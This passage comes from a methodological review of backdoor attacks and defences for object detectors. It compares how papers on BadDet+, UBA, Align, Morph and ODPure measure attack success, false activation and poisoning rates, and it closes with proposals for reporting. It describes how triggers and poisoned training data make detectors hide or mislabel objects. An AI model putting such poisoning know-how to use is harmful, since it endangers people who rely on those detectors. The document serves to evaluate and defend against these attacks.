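| BadDet+ | Faster R-CNN, COCO | 37.0 to 36.07 | 3% | 98.46% |

The UBA result is poor on both counts, and some of its successes are probably objects that the damaged detector misses even without a trigger. If it misses 30% of the test objects anyway, the trigger hides only this share of the rest:

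(44.36 − 30) / (100 − 30) = 20.5%

Dunnett and colleagues also tried higher poisoning rates on traffic signs. To show the loss in clean performance, they plotted attack success against the "mAP ratio", the backdoored detector's clean mAP divided by the clean detector's. UBA's attack success rose only modestly as its mAP ratio dropped sharply.

According to the BadDet+ paper, the attack is more successful than earlier ones without reducing mAP any further. That holds for disappearance attacks on DINO, where clean mAP was 41.58 after UBA and 44.09 after Align. But a user would compare the detector with clean ones, and a 12% loss is considerable by that standard.

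The success rate can also stay high while clean performance collapses. When Yin and colleagues made YOLOv5 mistake cars for people in thermal images, the size of the trigger hardly affected success:

| Trigger's width and height, as a share of the car's box | Change in person AP | Change in car AP | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.6 points | −0.9 points | 97.98% |
| 20% | −5.6 points | −3.4 points | 97.87% |
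| 14% | −17.5 points | −8.2 points | 97.85% |
| 10% | −36.0 points | −19.6 points | 98.09% |

The clean detector's AP for "person" was 79.1, so the smallest trigger reduced it by almost half. That trigger would rank best of the four if attack success were the only measure.

The detector may be confusing small triggers with ordinary warm spots on cars. A test of the trigger's brightness supports this. A mid-grey patch, which stands out least from the cars, lowered person AP by 10.4 points, whereas a black one lowered it by 0.1. Both had attack success rates of 97% to 98%.

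The scoring rule also helps keep the success rate high because it counts only cars that the backdoored detector finds without the trigger. Suppose the detector labels 40 of 100 clean cars as people instead of cars. The rule excludes those 40. If the trigger then works on 59 of the remaining 60, the success rate is 98%, even though the detector mislabels 40% of clean cars.

### Activation without the trigger

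Clean mAP can look normal even if a backdoor reacts to things that resemble its trigger, because ordinary test images may contain few of them. *CIS-BA* tests for this with a false trigger rate (FTR), measured on the video frames in which the person and the umbrella are not in the trigger arrangement:

FTR = non-trigger frames in which the attack occurs / all non-trigger frames

The rates for the three videos, in per cent, were:

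| Detector and attack | First video | Second video | Third video | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, misclassification | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.47 | 1.13 |
| YOLOv3, disappearance | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.40 | 0.47 |
| YOLOv8, misclassification | 0.78 | 0.00 | 10.99 | 3.92 |
| YOLOv8, disappearance | 0.31 | 0.09 | 4.47 | 1.62 |

The misclassification attack lowered YOLOv8's clean mAP@50 by only 0.18 points, which did not reveal the 10.99% false activation rate in the third video. A user might still notice false activations in daily use. If a tenth of the frames from a 60-frames-per-second camera showed a person and an umbrella in a non-trigger arrangement, a 3.92% rate would produce about 850 false activations an hour, totaling about 14 seconds of video.

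The team traced the false activations in the third video to arrangements very close to the trigger's boundary. The trigger requires the person's box to lie within the width of the umbrella's box, and the top of the person's box to lie between the umbrella's top and bottom. Suppose the umbrella's box runs horizontally from 100 to 200 pixels and the person's from 102 to 180. If the person moves 3 pixels to the left, the frame no longer contains the trigger, although it looks almost the same. A test with many such frames will give a higher FTR than one in which the umbrella is far away, so a paper should report the rate by distance from the boundary.

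A natural trigger can also appear in the "clean" test set. The person-and-umbrella trigger occurs in 1,779 of COCO's 118,287 training images. At the same frequency, about 75 of the 5,000 validation images would contain it. Unless the team removed them, part of the measured fall in clean mAP comes from the attack working as intended. The tester should score images that contain the trigger separately.

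Yin and colleagues tested near-misses in temperature. They wanted a heated trigger to work only within a chosen range, but at first triggers outside the range still succeeded more than half the time. The team then added training images in which a trigger at the wrong temperature left the labels unchanged. After that, misclassification succeeded outside the range at these rates:

| Brightness range that should activate the backdoor | Success inside | Success outside |
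|---|---|---|
| 0 to 63 | 96.75% | 5.40% |
| 64 to 127 | 95.93% | 12.83% |
| 128 to 191 | 96.58% | 20.05% |
| 192 to 255 | 96.61% | 6.38% |

The two middle ranges have the most false activations. This fits the boundary effect in *CIS-BA*, because each middle range has a boundary on both sides, while the outer ranges have a boundary on only one.

*FBAO* has a measure that sounds similar, the object-based miss-triggering rate (OMR), but it counts only objects that do carry the trigger. It complements the object-based attack success rate (OASR), and both depend on an IoU threshold k:

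OASR = triggered objects given the target class, with an IoU of at least k / all triggered objects

OMR = triggered objects given the target class, with an IoU below k / all triggered objects

OMR therefore measures badly placed boxes rather than false activations. For Faster R-CNN on COCO, the paper compares FBAO with a re-run of the regional attack from *BadDet*, with these results in per cent:

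| Attack | OASR, k = 0.5 | OMR, k = 0.5 | OASR, k = 0.8 | OMR, k = 0.8 | Sum at either k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBAO | 71.59 | 1.83 | 53.41 | 20.01 | 73.4 |
| Regional attack | 28.23 | 51.60 | 19.23 | 60.60 | 79.8 |

Raising k only moves objects from OASR to OMR, so the sum of the two stays the same. The regional attack has a higher sum than FBAO, so it produced the target class for more objects. FBAO's large lead in OASR comes entirely from better-placed boxes.

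The OMR should be zero at k = 0, because no IoU is below zero, but the paper reports 35.72% for the regional attack. The team may have counted boxes that don't touch the object, but the definition gives no rule for assigning such a box to a particular object.

The same paper also reports two control tests relevant to false activation. On images without the trigger, the backdoored detectors assigned the target class to 0.5% to 1.7% of objects at k = 0.3. Clean detectors did so for 3.1% to 5.9% of objects with the trigger, so the noise alone causes some errors. Neither test includes natural images that resemble the trigger. For FBAO, these might be grainy photographs taken in poor light, which a tester could imitate by adding increasingly strong camera noise to clean images.

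## Comparing success rates from different papers

Suppose a disappearance attack puts a trigger on each of ten people in four photographs. For each person, the table gives the highest confidence among the "person" boxes that still overlap that person enough to count, or zero if there are none:

| Image | Confidence left on each person |
|---|---|
| A | 0.10, 0.35, 0.45, 0.00 |
| B | 0.05, 0.20, 0.70 |
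| C | 0.40, 0.15 |
| D | 0.90 |

Without triggers, the detector finds everyone with a confidence above 0.5 except the fourth person in image A, whom it misses anyway. Different scoring rules give these success rates for the same detections:

| Rule | Cut-off 0.5 | Cut-off 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| People lost / all people | 8/10 = 80% | 5/10 = 50% |
| People newly lost / people found before | 7/9 = 77.8% | 4/9 = 44.4% |
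| Average of the four images' own rates | 66.7% | 41.7% |
| Images with at least one person lost | 3/4 = 75% | 3/4 = 75% |
| Images with everyone lost | 2/4 = 50% | 0/4 = 0% |

When papers use different cut-offs, the attack with the lower reported success rate can be the stronger one. For example, a second paper might report that its attack hides 60% of all people at a cut-off of 0.3, while the first attack hides 80% at 0.5. The second attack is stronger at 0.3, where the first hides only 50%.

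The rule that counts an attack as successful on an image if at least one person is hidden gives a success rate of 75% at both cut-offs, because images A, B and C each have someone hidden at both. A paper using this rule could truthfully report that the cut-off does not change its success rate, even though the number of hidden people falls from eight to five.

### The protocols of eight papers

The next table shows how eight papers from 2022 to 2026 score disappearance, or what they report instead of a success rate. "Not stated" means the paper gives no value for its scoring rule.

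| Paper | Unit | Denominator | IoU threshold | Confidence cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues (2022) | object | target-class boxes in the clean test set | above 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Luo and colleagues (2022) | none, only mAP on triggered images | none | 0.5 to 0.95 | not stated |
| Cheng and colleagues (2023) | object | triggered objects that the detector found before | above 0.5 to select objects, not stated for scoring | not stated |
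| *AnywhereDoor* (2024) | object | boxes returned without the trigger | above 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Dunnett and colleagues (2026) | object | all objects large enough for a trigger | 0.5 | not stated |
| *DETOUR* (2026) | image | all triggered images | not stated | not stated |
| Zeng and colleagues (2026) | attempt | all attempts to activate the backdoor | not stated | not stated |
| Wang and colleagues (2026) | trained detector | none, only a limit on triggered mAP@50 | 0.5 | not stated |

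The test conditions differ as well:

| Paper | Goals | Trigger size | Clean metric | Datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | all three | 9 to 49 pixels | mAP@50 | VOC, COCO |
| Luo and colleagues | disappearance | 10% of the box's width and height | mAP@50:95 | COCO |
| Cheng and colleagues | disappearance, generation | 10 to 30 pixels | mAP@50:95 | COCO |
| *AnywhereDoor* | all three | whole image | mAP@50:95 | VOC, COCO |
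| Dunnett and colleagues | disappearance, misclassification | 10% of the shortest side, 4 to 24 pixels | mAP@50:95 | COCO, traffic signs |
| *DETOUR* | all three | 50 pixels for the main rates | mAP@50 | VOC, COCO |
| Zeng and colleagues | all three | 15 or 29 pixels | mAP@50 | VOC, COCO |
| Wang and colleagues | all three | varies between detectors | mAP@50 | VOC, COCO |

No two papers match in every column. Only two state a confidence cut-off, and the cut-offs differ. The two video studies, *CIS-BA* and the T-shirt tests by Ma and colleagues, use another unit, the frame.

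### Where two papers agree

Figures from different papers can agree closely when one team copies the other's set-up. To test their defence, Zeng and colleagues rebuilt the *BadDet* attacks with the same poisoning rates and the same kind of half-transparent chessboard trigger. They also took their definition of success from *BadDet*. Their success rates for Faster R-CNN before any defence, in per cent, are close to the originals for two of the three goals:

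| Attack and dataset | Chan and colleagues | Zeng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Disappearance, VOC | 67.3 | 69.3 |
| Disappearance, COCO | 80.0 | 81.7 |
| Generation, VOC | 98.1 | 98.4 |
| Generation, COCO | 95.4 | 95.4 |
| Regional misclassification, VOC | 88.2 | 94.6 |
| Regional misclassification, COCO | 62.8 | 91.9 |

The last two rows assume that the newer misclassification attack is the regional one, which its 29-pixel trigger suggests. The gap of 29 points on COCO is far too large to put down to chance. A different denominator could explain it. Chan and colleagues divide by all objects outside the target class, including those the detector never finds. If the newer paper counts only objects that the detector finds, the older rate should equal the newer one multiplied by the share found. The shares would have to be:

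COCO: 62.8 / 91.9 = 68%

VOC: 88.2 / 94.6 = 93%

Both are believable, since COCO has many small objects that detectors miss. But *ODPure* doesn't define an "attempt" closely enough to confirm this explanation.

### Original claims and re-runs

Dunnett and colleagues re-ran several older attacks for comparison with BadDet+. Their results look much worse for UBA and Align than the original papers do:

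| Attack and detector on COCO | Original result | Re-run |
|---|---|---|
| UBA, Faster R-CNN | mAP of 10.6 on triggered images | mAP of 3.75, 44.36% of objects vanish |
| Align, Faster R-CNN | 77.0% vanish | 61.81% with triggers of the training size, 38.23% with scaled ones |
| Align, DETR | 50.7% vanish | not re-run |
| Align, YOLOv3 | 93.5% vanish | not re-run |

For UBA, mAP fell even lower in the re-run, which doesn't contradict the original measurement. But it was wrong to infer from low mAP that objects had vanished.

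The re-run also capped the trigger at 24 by 24 pixels. On an object of 400 by 400 pixels, the original patch measured 40 by 40, so the re-run's trigger had about a third of the area. The smaller trigger could explain part of the low disappearance rate on large objects.

For Align, the re-run is a harsher result than the table suggests. Cheng and colleagues counted only objects that the detector had found without the trigger, whereas the re-run counted every eligible object, which raises a disappearance rate. If the detector found 80% of the eligible objects without triggers, and the trigger never revealed a missed one, the rate among those objects would be:

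1 − (1 − 0.6181) / 0.80 = 52%

However, the re-run left out the detectors on which Align had done best. Cheng and colleagues' main claim, a success rate above 92% with 5% of the training images poisoned, comes from YOLOv3. Dunnett and colleagues used no YOLO model on COCO. They used YOLOv5 on traffic signs but excluded Align there because its fixed number of background triggers would have needed recalculating for images of such different sizes. Their results are evidence against Align as a general method, but the YOLOv3 claim remains untested.

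Morph had a different aim. Doan and colleagues (2024) found that attacks trained with edited triggers worked less well with physical ones, and they designed Morph to reduce the loss. It inserts extra objects into empty parts of training images, including pictures of real triggers. These are the misclassification rates from the re-run with fixed trigger positions, in per cent:

| Detector | BadDet, edited to physical | Morph, edited to physical |
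|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 93.25 to 79.79 | 59.98 to 76.71 |
| Faster R-CNN | 95.74 to 94.06 | 70.62 to 75.72 |
| DINO | 94.05 to 79.83 | 22.32 to 42.12 |
| YOLOv5 | 96.57 to 82.08 | 66.37 to 73.71 |

When the test moved to physical signs, Morph's success rate rose on all four detectors and BadDet's fell. That supports the idea behind Morph. But BadDet still had the higher rate on physical signs with every detector, so the attack that loses less between two tests isn't necessarily the stronger one.

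The disappearance figures for Morph are weaker evidence about the original attack, because Dunnett and colleagues had to change it from an attack on chosen classes to one on any class. Their version made 8% to 55% of physical signs disappear, depending on the detector. Doan and colleagues made no claims about that version.

### A re-test by a rival team

This re-test comes from a paper that also proposes its own attack. The results may still be correct, but readers have reason to check whether the attacks were compared on equal terms, and in three respects they were not.

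BadDet+ adds a penalty to the training loss, so the attacker must control the training code. UBA, Align and the original BadDet require only the ability to alter training data. BadDet+ also poisoned 50% of the data by its own count, while the competing attacks ran at their default rates. It tuned the penalty weight λ to balance clean mAP against attack success, using 1 for three detectors and 0.001 for YOLOv5.

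Dunnett and colleagues defend the stronger attacker as realistic. Companies often pay a cloud service to train their models or start from someone else's trained weights, and researchers who study image classifiers routinely assume such an attacker. Dunnett and colleagues also argue that they needed the stronger attacker because poisoned data alone did not produce reliable attacks.

The T-shirt tests by Ma and colleagues provide some independent support, since their attack on Faster R-CNN worked far better when the attacker controlled training.

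The evidence suggests that disappearance attacks using only poisoned data work on some detectors and fail on others. Dunnett and colleagues conclude more broadly that these attacks need control of training, but their own results include an exception. On COCO with DINO, UBA used only poisoned data and hid slightly more objects than BadDet+, although its clean mAP was about 3 points lower. Align's 93.5% on YOLOv3 is a second exception, if it holds up.

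The success rates aren't interchangeable, even though the stronger attacker is realistic. UBA, Align and BadDet+ all threaten someone who buys a finished detector, but BadDet+ doesn't threaten someone who downloads a dataset and trains the detector themselves.

### What a poisoning rate counts

The 50% for BadDet+ looks like a large advantage over rivals with lower rates, but each method counts something different. Suppose a training set has 100 images, each with seven objects large enough for a trigger and four empty grid cells. A poisoning rate of 10% then means:

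| Attack | What the rate is a share of | Triggers at a rate of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| BadDet+, and BadDet in the re-test | images, with one triggered object in each | 10 |
| UBA | objects | 70 |
| Align, disappearance | images, with five background triggers in each | 50 |
| Morph | empty grid cells, each with a chance of receiving a triggered object | about 40 |

By this count, BadDet+ at 50% uses 50 triggers. UBA uses 175 at 25% and 35 at 5%, and the two papers give different original rates for it. BadDet+ therefore had more triggers than UBA if the team used the 5% rate, and fewer if it used 25%.

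Rates by object and by image also measure different kinds of exposure. If an attacker poisons each object with a probability of 5%, the share of seven-object images with at least one poisoned object is:

1 − 0.95⁷ = 30%

Somebody who checks the dataset image by image would find about 30% of the images altered, not 5%.

For Align, Cheng and colleagues by default poisoned 10% of images for the two YOLO models but 100% for DETR and Faster R-CNN. If the re-test used that default on Faster R-CNN, poisoning more images can't improve Align's result there.

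The stated poisoning rate can also exceed the actual rate. BadDet+ can only poison images that contain at least one object large enough for a trigger. If only 60 of 100 images qualify, stated rates of 75% and 100% both result in the same 60 poisoned images.

### What higher rates changed

To answer the objection about unequal rates, Dunnett and colleagues varied the poisoning rate on traffic signs with random trigger positions.

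On FCOS, UBA improved at poisoning rates above 25% but never came close to BadDet+. Morph hardly changed. BadDet+ improved steadily from 1% to 30% and did best between 30% and 75%, with a moderate loss of clean mAP.

For misclassification, the team compared BadDet with BadDet+ at the same poisoning rates. As the rate rose, BadDet gave the false label to more signs and left the original label on fewer. It eventually suppressed most duplicates on DINO and YOLOv5, but many remained on FCOS and Faster R-CNN even at 100%. This is the fairest comparison in the re-test because both attacks define the rate the same way and put one trigger in each poisoned image. They differ mainly in BadDet+'s penalty, which clearly helps on FCOS and Faster R-CNN.

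The sweep is less informative about disappearance because it doesn't include Align or COCO, and it uses random positions, the setting in which UBA did worst. On FCOS, for example, UBA hid 61.91% of signs with fixed positions and 32.79% with random ones.

A direct control for disappearance would delete the label of one triggered object in half of the training images and set λ to zero, so that only the penalty differed from BadDet+. The team varied λ with every eligible image poisoned, but tested no value below 0.001. On FCOS and DINO, the results were fairly stable from 0.001 to 10. Perhaps a tiny penalty is enough because it adds up over every box that overlaps the triggered object, or perhaps the altered labels cause most of the effect. A run with λ at zero would help decide between these explanations.

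### When a defence lowers the success rate

The same problems affect tests of defences, because most of them report how far the attack success rate falls. Against a misclassification attack, a defence has to remove the false label and also bring back the right one. Suppose an attack makes a detector report triggered stop signs as speed limit signs, and a tester tries two defences on 100 of them:

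| | False label | Right label | No box | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 95 | 5 | 0 | 95% |
| Defence A | 3 | 92 | 5 | 3% |
| Defence B | 3 | 40 | 57 | 3% |

Both defences lower the success rate to 3%, but B mostly replaces one attack with another, because the car now misses 57 of the stop signs. The true detection rate (TDR) shows the difference, at 92% for A and 40% for B.

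A comparison by Zeng and colleagues may be a real case of this. They tested *ODPure* against ZIP, a method that cleans images for classifiers, on a YOLO detector with a misclassification backdoor. On COCO, ZIP lowered attack success from 94.6% to 2.8%, and *ODPure* lowered it to 1.5%. These success rates are close, but mAP was 30.6 with ZIP and 52.0 with *ODPure*.

The paper describes ZIP's result as a fall in mAP from 52.8 to 30.6. The starting figure is probably a mix-up, because another table in the paper gives 52.8 as the same attacked detector's mAP on clean images and only 0.4 on triggered ones. If the 30.6 was measured on triggered images, ZIP raised mAP by 30 points, though the result is still far below the clean score.

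The opposite can also happen, as with the Poké Ball sticker. When the trigger was a plain white patch, *ODPure* raised the YOLO detector's mAP on triggered COCO images from 4.5 to 44.6, but the attack still succeeded on 62.3% of attempts.

For disappearance attacks, mAP can make a partial defence look complete. *ODPure* lowered the attack's success on the same type of detector from 99.9% to 25.4%, while mAP rose from 52.4 to 54.1, slightly above the clean score of 54.0. A reader with only the mAP would conclude that the detector now found everyone the attack had hidden, although a quarter of the attempts still succeeded. Any detector might miss some of those people after the image processing. Testing a clean detector with the same defence would show whether this happens.

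Luo and colleagues used mAP to argue that UBA survives a defence. When they removed the least active neurons from the backdoored detector, mAP on triggered images fell further instead of recovering. But removing neurons can damage any detector, so the fall could mean either that the backdoor survived or that the detector was losing its ability to find objects at all. Counting vanished objects with and without triggers would have distinguished the two.

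Dunnett and colleagues set a better example by reporting both attack success and TDR when they heavily compressed the test images as JPEGs to disrupt the BadDet+ misclassification attack. At a quality setting of 25, attack success stayed above 60% and TDR stayed below 45%. Together, the two rates show that the compression weakened the attack but that more than half of the objects still lacked their correct label.

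### How the choice of test attacks affects a defence

Some defences try to identify which detectors contain a backdoor, rather than repair images. To test one of these, Wang and colleagues trained detectors with backdoors and discarded those on which the attack had failed, keeping only detectors whose mAP@50 was above 60 on clean images and below 5 on triggered ones.

This filter keeps only detectors with high clean mAP and backdoors that greatly reduce mAP on triggered images. It would exclude all of the COCO detectors in *ODPure*, because their clean mAP@50 was between 48.9 and 55.3. It would also exclude the global misclassification attack by Chan and colleagues on Faster R-CNN with VOC, because mAP on triggered images was still 57.3.

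An attack that hides only one of VOC's 20 classes could never pass, because it lowers mAP by at most 5 points.

The filter suits the scene-level attacks in the main test, two of which come from *Detector Collapse* (2024) and affect the whole image. The method flagged detectors correctly 96.99% of the time on average, using the decision threshold that was most accurate on those same detectors. It compares the classes of the detector's candidate boxes with the class frequencies in the training data. An attack severe enough to destroy mAP could well shift those classes more than a subtle one.

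The paper's further tests fit this. Their metric is AUROC, the chance that the method ranks a random backdoored detector as more suspicious than a random clean one. AUROC averages 0.97 over the 12 main settings and 0.87 over 18 further settings on VOC, which add narrower attacks from *BadDet* and two more detector types. The new detector types may account for some of the drop.

Incomplete reporting is common in research on backdoor defences generally. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on these defences from leading security and AI venues. About 65% of the papers from AI conferences report attack success, but only 48% report accuracy on clean inputs. For papers from security conferences, the figures are about 80% and 39%. Most of the papers don't discuss what the defence does to a model that has no backdoor.

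The team also ran more than 3,000 experiments of its own. On the large ImageNet dataset, only one defence combined a low attack success rate with high clean accuracy. The others either failed to stop the attack or greatly reduced clean accuracy. These experiments used image classifiers, so they don't show how often the same thing happens with detectors. A detector can also fail in one more way, by returning no box at all.

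### What a paper should report

A reader can interpret a success rate, and sometimes convert it, if the paper gives these details:

- The unit, the numerator and the denominator as counts, including how many objects the detector missed without the trigger.
- Whether a box of another class counts as a detection, and whether the original label remained.
- The IoU threshold, the confidence cut-off and the NMS setting, with results at several cut-offs.
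- Which objects received triggers, how large the triggers were relative to them, and whether the tester added one at a time.
- How many training images and how many objects the attacker altered, and whether the attacker also controlled training.
- The same measurements for a clean detector and for images without triggers.
- Clean mAP on both scales and the AP of each affected class, over several training runs.
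- For a defence, the shares of triggered objects with the false label, the right label, both and neither.

Even with a full list, readers are limited to the scoring rule that the team chose. Publishing the detector's raw output would let them apply their own. For example, readers can calculate every rate in this section's table from the ten confidences that precede it and the note about the fourth person in image A, but they couldn't calculate the other rates from "80%" alone.

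The files would be small. A box needs four coordinates, a class and a score, which take 24 bytes at four bytes per number. With 100 boxes for each of COCO's 5,000 validation images:

5,000 × 100 × 24 bytes = 12 MB

Running a backdoored and a clean detector on images with and without triggers would produce four such files, or 48 MB. Testing one trigger at a time would take more space, because each photograph appears once for every triggered object. The files should include boxes with very low scores, since readers can't compute results at a threshold of 0.1 if boxes scoring below 0.3 are missing. They should also record the position of each trigger and the ground-truth boxes. Storing the boxes from before NMS would take more space but would let readers change the NMS settings too.

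Source code is less useful than stored detections for re-scoring an attack. About 80% of the papers in the review by Abad and colleagues come with code, but re-scoring an attack from code alone requires training the detector again, which may produce a different one. The re-run of UBA on Faster R-CNN, for example, lost far more clean mAP than the original. Stored detections would have let Dunnett and colleagues count the vanished objects in the original experiment. A team can also publish detections without releasing a working backdoored detector.

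Re-scoring stored boxes can show how another cut-off, denominator or class rule would change the result. But testing a different trigger size or position requires new test images, and testing a different poisoning rate requires training a new detector.
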